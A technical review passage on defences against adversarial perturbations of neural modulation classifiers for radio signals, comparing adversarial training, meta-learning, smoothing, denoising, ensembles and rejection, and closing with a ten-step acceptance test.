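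The largest gain came against FGSM at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, an attack that would be hard to hide because its perturbation is only 2 dB below the window's power. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler consider a perturbation hidden only if it is more than 10 dB below the signal, and neither the 0.003 nor the 0.005 level meets that criterion.

It is also surprising that a classifier could reach 60% accuracy with interference nearly as strong as the signal. One possible reason is label leaking, which is known from image classification. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so if the attacked network is fixed, the perturbation's pattern of signs can reveal the label. The retrained classifier may have learned to read the perturbation instead of the signal. Testing it with perturbations computed on a different network would show whether this happened.

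### Learning from many attacks at once

Owfi and colleagues wanted a classifier that could cope with new attacks and new radio conditions at the same time. They combined five attack methods (FGSM, PGD, a momentum method, Carlini–Wagner and the principal-component attack) with 11 surrogate networks to get 55 sources of perturbations. They treated each source as a separate task in meta-learning, which aims to find weights that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

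In each round of this training, the program picks a task and splits its perturbed windows into two sets. It makes a temporary copy of the classifier and trains the copy for a few steps on the first set. Then it measures the copy's loss on the second set and changes the original weights so that the same short training would have given the copy a lower loss.

The classifier learned from RML2016.10a and was tested on RML2018.01a, using seven modulations that both datasets contain. These are the accuracies under attack, converted from the published error rates:

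| Training on the first dataset | No further training | 10 labelled windows per modulation | The same 10, with domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| Clean windows | 20.4% | 36.2% | 43.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 34.0% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| Meta-learning | 46.4% | 54.8% | 60.9% |

Domain adaptation also uses unlabelled windows from the new dataset. A second network is trained to identify which dataset a window came from, while the classifier learns internal features that prevent this. The 14.3% in the first row is one in seven, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

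Meta-learning took 610 seconds of initial training, against 420 for ordinary adversarial training and 382 for clean training. But the meta-learned network then needed only 5 labelled windows per modulation and half a second of domain adaptation to reach roughly the same accuracy that the adversarially trained network reached with 15 windows and 1.7 seconds.

The test attacks that Owfi and colleagues describe as completely unseen were new only as pairings. They held back 5 of the 55 pairings, and each attack method appears in 11, so the classifier must have been trained on every method. They also report no PSR and no accuracy for unattacked signals from the new dataset. The improvement may come as much from better handling of that dataset as from resistance to attack.

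### Smoothing the answer with noise

A perturbation has to point in a particular direction to work, and random noise can change that direction. Randomized smoothing therefore uses noise in both training and operation. The defender adds several noisy copies of each window to the training data. During operation, the defender classifies several noisy copies of each received window and takes a vote.

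Kim and colleagues tested the training stage on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. VT-CNN2 trained with ten copies per window and a noise standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.001 or 0.005 was more accurate than the original network at every perturbation power they tried. A larger $\sigma$ reduced accuracy. Using more copies made the network more robust but slowed training. They point out that the training set had fewer windows than the network had weights, so some of the improvement probably comes simply from having more data.

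In the voting stage, they classified 20 noisy copies of each window. One was a QAM64 signal that the attacker had disguised as QAM16. Fourteen copies came out as QAM64 and six as QAM16. A majority vote would have given the right answer, but the classifier answers only if the lead is too large to be luck. If both labels were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur with probability

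$$2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac1{2^{20}}\approx0.115$$

This exceeds the 0.05 allowed at 95% confidence, so the classifier abstained. A split of 15 to 5 would have been enough, since its probability is 0.041. More copies would also help, since 28 votes to 12, in the same proportions, has a probability of about 0.017. In a second example, the attacker had disguised QAM64 as 8PSK, and the classifier labelled all 20 copies as QAM64.

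The method's appeal is that it can give a guarantee, called a certificate, against every attack up to some size. If a label wins a share of at least $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p_A$ is more than half, the standard result is that no perturbation with a norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the vote's outcome. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee says that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

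Kim and colleagues don't report $R$, but it can be estimated. If all 20 votes agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.861 with 95% confidence, so $R$ is about $1.08\,\sigma$. The smoothing noise has a typical norm of $16\,\sigma$ over the 256 values in a window, so the certified perturbation is 23 dB weaker than the noise. To certify a PSR of −20 dB, the defender would have to add noise 3 dB stronger than the signal, and few classifiers work with that much noise. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the difference falls to 12 dB, but the receiver would have to run the network 100,000 times per window.

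Longer windows widen the gap, which reaches 32 dB for 1,024 I/Q pairs and 20 votes. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler also object to certificates in radio because the defender can't easily say how strong the attacker's perturbation will be. Smoothing may still work well against perturbations larger than it can certify, but then it needs the same testing as any other defence.

### Cleaning the signal before classification

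A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before classification, without changing the classifier. The simplest way is to filter out frequencies outside the signal's band, though the band-limited attack of Wen and colleagues still worked after such filtering. An autoencoder is more flexible. This network compresses each window through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, which should discard whatever doesn't look like a signal.

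Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler rebuilt an autoencoder defence by Sahay and colleagues, with layers of 256, 128, 64, 128 and 256 units. On RML2016.10a at high SNR, accuracy with the defence was about 50% under FGSM with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, which corresponds to a PSR of about −16 dB. Sahay and colleagues had tested only weak perturbations, and under stronger ones accuracy fell towards 10%.

Liu and colleagues built a denoiser based on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Their training mixes a clean window $x$ with random noise $n$ in a proportion set by $t$:

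$$x_t=t\,x+(1-t)\,n$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the clean window. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the clean window $\hat x$. Although the paper defines the loss through the speed at which $x_t$ changes with $t$, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|_2^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

so training rewards accurate reconstruction, most of all when little noise is present. The network is a small transformer that divides 1,024 I/Q pairs into 64 segments and compares them with each other.

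In operation, the receiver feeds the whole window into the network with a fixed value of $t$ and classifies the result. A low $t$ tells the network to expect a lot of noise, so it removes more. On the 10 dB portion of RML2018.01a, the choice of $t$ had these effects on accuracy:

| $t$ | No attack | PGD, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | PGD, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Carlini–Wagner, 9 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
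| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% | 61.3% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 70.7% |

At $t=0.70$, the attack hardly matters because the denoiser has already destroyed much of what distinguishes the modulations. A mismatch in scale may be one avoidable cause of this damage. At $t=0.85$, the network trained on windows at 85% of their normal amplitude, but the receiver feeds it windows at full amplitude.

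Liu and colleagues chose $t = 0.85$ as a compromise. They say that this setting needs no information about the attack, but they chose it after seeing the results for seven attacks. A fair test would fix $t$ using one set of attacks and report accuracy on others.

Their main comparison is with adversarial training. At 0.85, the denoiser was at least 21% better in relative terms under PGD and 10% better without an attack, which implies about 63.5% accuracy for the adversarially trained network on clean signals. The denoiser took 1.2 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training. Unlike adversarial training, however, it requires running an extra network for every classification.

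Dong and colleagues remove individual sample positions instead of cleaning the whole window. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. The score for the true modulation is approximately a baseline plus one contribution per sample:

$$\hat y\approx\Phi_0+\sum_i\Phi_i$$

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 and three samples contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.6. The score is 0.3, and dropping the third sample would raise it to about 0.9. Exact Shapley values would require a separate network for every subset of samples, so Dong and colleagues estimate them by averaging gradients between the window and reference windows. Their scheme first detects an attack, then drops the positions with negative contributions, and finally fine-tunes the classifier on perturbed windows with the same positions missing.

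The calculation needs some labelled examples because it uses the true modulation, which a receiver doesn't know for the signals it is trying to classify. The scheme also depends on the first stage detecting the attack.

### Combining several networks

Perturbations designed to fool one network are often less effective against another, so a group of different networks may outvote the fooled one. Sahay and colleagues proposed averaging the outputs of networks that read I/Q samples and networks that read the frequency spectrum. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler rebuilt this ensemble with six networks, using a fully connected, a convolutional and a recurrent network for each kind of input.

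Under FGSM at a PSR of about −16 dB, the group reached nearly 50% accuracy at high SNR, while the two-step scheme exceeded 60%. The group was more accurate between −10 and 5 dB SNR. The spectrum networks were less accurate than in the original study. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler attribute this to having 11 modulations instead of 4. They also suggest that the conversion loses timing information, but the conversion is reversible, so the same information may only have been harder for the networks to use.

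This defence requires training and running six networks. An attacker who knows all six can attack their average directly, so the group adds real protection only if no single perturbation makes most of them misclassify the signal.

### Rejecting doubtful windows

A classifier that can reject an input can avoid some errors even when it can't recover the right label. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues use this approach, known as neural rejection, in their countermeasure for radio signals. The classifier rejects a window if its highest modulation score is below a threshold.

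The difficulty lies in choosing the threshold. Conformal detection sets it from data. The defender chooses a score that is high for unusual windows, such as 1 minus the classifier's top probability, and measures it on $n$ clean windows that played no part in training. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are those scores and $s$ is the score of a new window, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 calibration windows score at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.02. A detector that flags every window with $p$ at most 0.05 will flag no more than 5% of clean windows on average, whatever the classifier or the score.

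This guarantee has two limits. It covers only false alarms, so an attack whose windows have ordinary scores goes undetected. It also requires new clean windows to resemble the calibration windows, and a change in SNR, channel or equipment breaks that condition. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a radio, because a receiver taking a million samples per second processes about 7,800 windows of 128 samples each second and would raise about 390 false alarms in that time.

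Weak perturbations are hard to detect from a single window, as the strength estimator in the two-step scheme shows. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler publish its errors, so we can evaluate it as a detector. It flagged 76% of windows at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, 96% at 0.003 and 99% at 0.005, but also 31% of clean windows.

Detectors can also use other statistics, such as the peak-to-average power ratio or the distribution of the classifier's output probabilities. Combining many windows from one transmission would reduce false alarms if the errors on successive windows are not all alike.

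### The defences compared

The table gives the clearest published result for each defence. It lists accuracy under attack first without the defence, then with it. "Not given" means the study reports no number or only shows it in a plot.

| Defence | Signals and SNR | Attack and PSR | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Extra computation | Attack computed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
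| Adversarial training, VT-CNN2 | RML2018.01a, −20 to 30 dB | PGD, −20 dB | 5.1% → 25.1% | 45.2% → 37.2% | About 8 times the training | Defended network |
| Adversarial training, ResNet | RML2018.01a, −20 to 30 dB | PGD, −20 dB | 17.7% → 32.5% | 60.8% → 36.1% | About 8 times the training | Defended network |
| Two-step scheme | RML2016.10a, high SNR | FGSM, about −2 dB | About 10% → 60% | About 80% → 76% | Several classifiers and an estimator | Undefended network |
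| Meta-learning, no adaptation | Seven modulations of RML2018.01a | Five methods, PSR not given | 20.4% → 46.4% | Not given | 610 s of training instead of 382 s | Surrogates |
| Randomized smoothing | RML2016.10a, 10 dB | Gradient attack, several powers | Not given | Not given | 20 classifications per window | Not stated |
| Autoencoder | RML2016.10a, high SNR | FGSM, about −16 dB | Not given → about 50% | Not given | One more network per window | Undefended network |
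| Six networks | RML2016.10a, high SNR | FGSM, about −16 dB | Not given → nearly 50% | Not given | Six networks per window | Undefended network |
| Diffusion-style denoiser | RML2018.01a, 10 dB | PGD, $\varepsilon$ 0.1 to 0.2, PSR not given | Not given → 42.3% to 37.1% | Not given → 70.0% | 1.2 hours of training, one more network per window | No attack through the denoiser described |

As the last column shows, adversarial training is the only defence here with published figures under an attack computed against the defence itself. That puts it ahead of the two-step scheme, even though its gain is mediocre and the two-step scheme's is by far the largest.

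### Attacking the defence and the classifier together

An adaptive attack treats everything between the antenna and the final answer as one system. If $D$ is a denoiser and $f$ the classifier, the attacker computes the gradient of

$$L\big(f(D(x+r)),\,y\big)$$

with respect to $r$. An ordinary white-box attack would use $L(f(x+r),y)$ and leave the denoiser out, so the denoiser may remove exactly the part that does the damage. With both in the calculation, PGD looks for perturbations that survive cleaning.

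Each kind of defence needs its own version of this attack:

- **Adversarial training** adds no new component, so PGD on the retrained weights is already adaptive.
- **A group of networks** calls for the gradient of the averaged output.
- **Smoothing** calls for gradients averaged over many noisy copies.
- **Rejection** gives the attacker two goals, a wrong label and an ordinary score. The attacker can maximise $L-\lambda\max(0,\,s-\tau)$, where $s$ is the suspicion score, $\tau$ the alarm threshold and $\lambda$ the weight on staying below it.
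- **The two-step scheme** has a switch in the middle, which has no useful gradient. The attacker can compute one perturbation against each branch and keep any that the estimator sends to that branch and the branch then mislabels.

Maroto and colleagues ran the right attack for their defence. Its 20 steps were long enough to cross the permitted range, though more steps and restarts might have lowered the figures further. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler assume the attacker has stolen the original network's weights, and they compute the perturbations on that network, so this is a transfer attack on the defended classifier. Owfi and colleagues use surrogates throughout, which is realistic for an outsider but doesn't test an attacker who has the defended weights. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attack after retraining with noise.

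Liu and colleagues don't describe an attack through the denoiser, and their results suggest that they didn't run one. AutoAttack combines four methods, including improved forms of PGD, so it should lower accuracy more than plain PGD does. At $t=0.85$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, however, accuracy was 46.7% under AutoAttack and 42.3% under PGD. This would make sense if both attacks targeted the classifier without the denoiser, because a denoiser can easily undo a perturbation that only just crosses that classifier's boundary.

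The same explanation would account for the denoiser's wide lead over adversarial training under DeepFool (60.1% against 30.2%). DeepFool transfers badly, so the low figure for adversarial training suggests that the attack was computed on the retrained network's own weights. If so, the comparison was uneven, because the attack on the denoiser was not tailored to that defence. DeepFool also uses as much power as it needs, and without the PSR we can't tell whether it needed more against the retrained network.

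### How a weak defence can look strong

Some defences stop the attacker's calculation without protecting the classifier. Suppose a toy receiver rounds every value to the nearest 0.1 and outputs BPSK if the first value is larger than the second. A window of (0.22, 0.14) becomes (0.2, 0.1), so the receiver outputs BPSK. A tiny change to either value doesn't alter the rounded result, so the gradient is zero and FGSM produces no perturbation, which makes the receiver appear immune.

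An attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. Lowering the first value by 0.08 and raising the second by the same amount gives (0.14, 0.22), which rounds to (0.1, 0.2), and the classifier's answer changes. The rounding hid the gradient but didn't remove the weakness. Random choices inside the network, switches between branches and very steep output functions can hide the gradient in the same way.

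When a defence hides the gradient or an attack is faulty, an attacker who knows less about the model may do more damage, or accuracy may hardly fall as the permitted power grows. The adversarially trained ResNet shows the second pattern, since the version trained at −15 dB lost only three points of accuracy between no attack and the strongest one. It may be robust on the signals it still recognises, but Maroto and colleagues didn't test perturbations strong enough to settle this.

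A defence can also work only against the attack it was trained on. When Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler trained the two-step scheme on FGSM and tested it with DeepFool, accuracy at positive SNRs rose by 8% over the undefended classifier. When they trained it on DeepFool, accuracy reached 57% at high SNR. They obtained their headline 50-point gain by training and testing with the same attack method, on perturbations computed from the same network.

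A strong perturbation, at a PSR of −20 dB, can change the true modulation of QAM16 and QAM64 signals, so low accuracy on those two doesn't always mean that the defence has failed.

### Whether robust training finds better features

Maroto and colleagues argue that adversarial training has a second benefit, because the network comes to rely on the same evidence as the optimal likelihood classifier. With ideal timing and a channel gain of 1, the gradient of that classifier's log-likelihood with respect to a received value $r_n$ is

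$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\sum_k w_k\,(s_k-r_n)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise power and $w_k$ is the probability that the transmitter sent point $s_k$, given the received value and the modulation. The nearest points have the largest weights. Someone who wants the optimal classifier to answer BPSK would therefore push each received value towards a BPSK point.

To see whether a network responds in the same way, they simulated 16 digital modulations with noise 20 dB below the signal. They trained VT-CNN2 with and without adversarial training, and computed FGSM perturbations that raise the score for BPSK. With ordinary training, the perturbation moved the symbols of a BPSK signal in seemingly random directions while making the network more confident. With adversarial training, it pulled the Q values towards zero, where BPSK has them. For a QPSK signal, the perturbation for the adversarially trained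 network moved the symbols further towards the BPSK points than the one for the ordinary network. Even so, only the ordinary network changed its classification to BPSK.

This is good evidence that the two networks use different features, and that the second uses one an engineer would recognise. But the published constellations show only two signals, one network design and a channel with only noise. The resemblance is also partial, because an optimal classifier would pull the I values towards the BPSK points as well, and the trained network didn't. Maroto and colleagues suggest this is because, in their dataset, only BPSK and four-level amplitude modulation have almost no Q component, which makes Q the more useful clue.

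The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with the argument. The optimal classifier is by definition the most accurate on clean signals, so a network that came closer to it in every respect should become more accurate. Adversarial training instead lowered ResNet's accuracy by 25 points. It probably makes the network drop fragile features, some of which were useful, and keep a few robust ones that the optimal classifier also uses.

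Maroto and colleagues expect these features to be more reliable when the channel changes, but they didn't test this. In Owfi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy on the new dataset from 20% to 34%. Every test signal was also under attack, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handling of the new conditions.

### A test for accepting a defended classifier

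The order of these steps matters, because a mistake in an early one makes the later results meaningless.

1. **Write down the threat model.** State where the perturbation enters and what the attacker knows, including whether the attacker knows the defence. Set a PSR limit for each modulation that is low enough to leave the true modulation intact.
2. **Measure the cost without an attack.** Compare the defended and undefended classifiers on the same clean windows, by SNR and by modulation. Count rejected windows separately, and work out what share of signals an attacker would have to perturb before the defence pays for itself.
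3. **Check the attack on the undefended classifier.** If PGD can't bring that accuracy close to zero, repair the attack before going on.
4. **Attack the whole defence.** Send gradients through every component, replace any step that blocks them with a smooth approximation, and average over any random choices. Use many steps and several random starts.
5. **Raise the power until the classifier fails.** Accuracy should fall to zero by the time the perturbation is stronger than the signal. A curve that levels off earlier suggests hidden gradients.
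6. **Try attackers who know less.** Transfer perturbations from the undefended network and from one trained separately, and run an attack without gradients. If any of these does more damage than the attack in step 4, return to step 4.
7. **Use attacks that played no part in training.** Include a power-limited attack, a band-limited one, a universal perturbation and a Carlini–Wagner attack with a large margin. Test strengths between and beyond the training levels.
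8. **Change the radio conditions.** Repeat the clean and attacked tests with a different channel, noise level and receiver. Recheck the false-alarm rate of any detector, because its calibration may no longer hold.
9. **Time it.** At a million samples per second, a receiver that classifies every window of 128 samples has 128 microseconds for each. Twenty noisy copies or six networks have to fit into that time.
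10. **Combine the attacks window by window.** Count a window as correct only if the classifier survives every attack on it. Two attacks that each fool 40% of windows can fool up to 80% between them. Use this combined accuracy to decide whether to accept the classifier, and report the result for a realistic radio attacker next to it.
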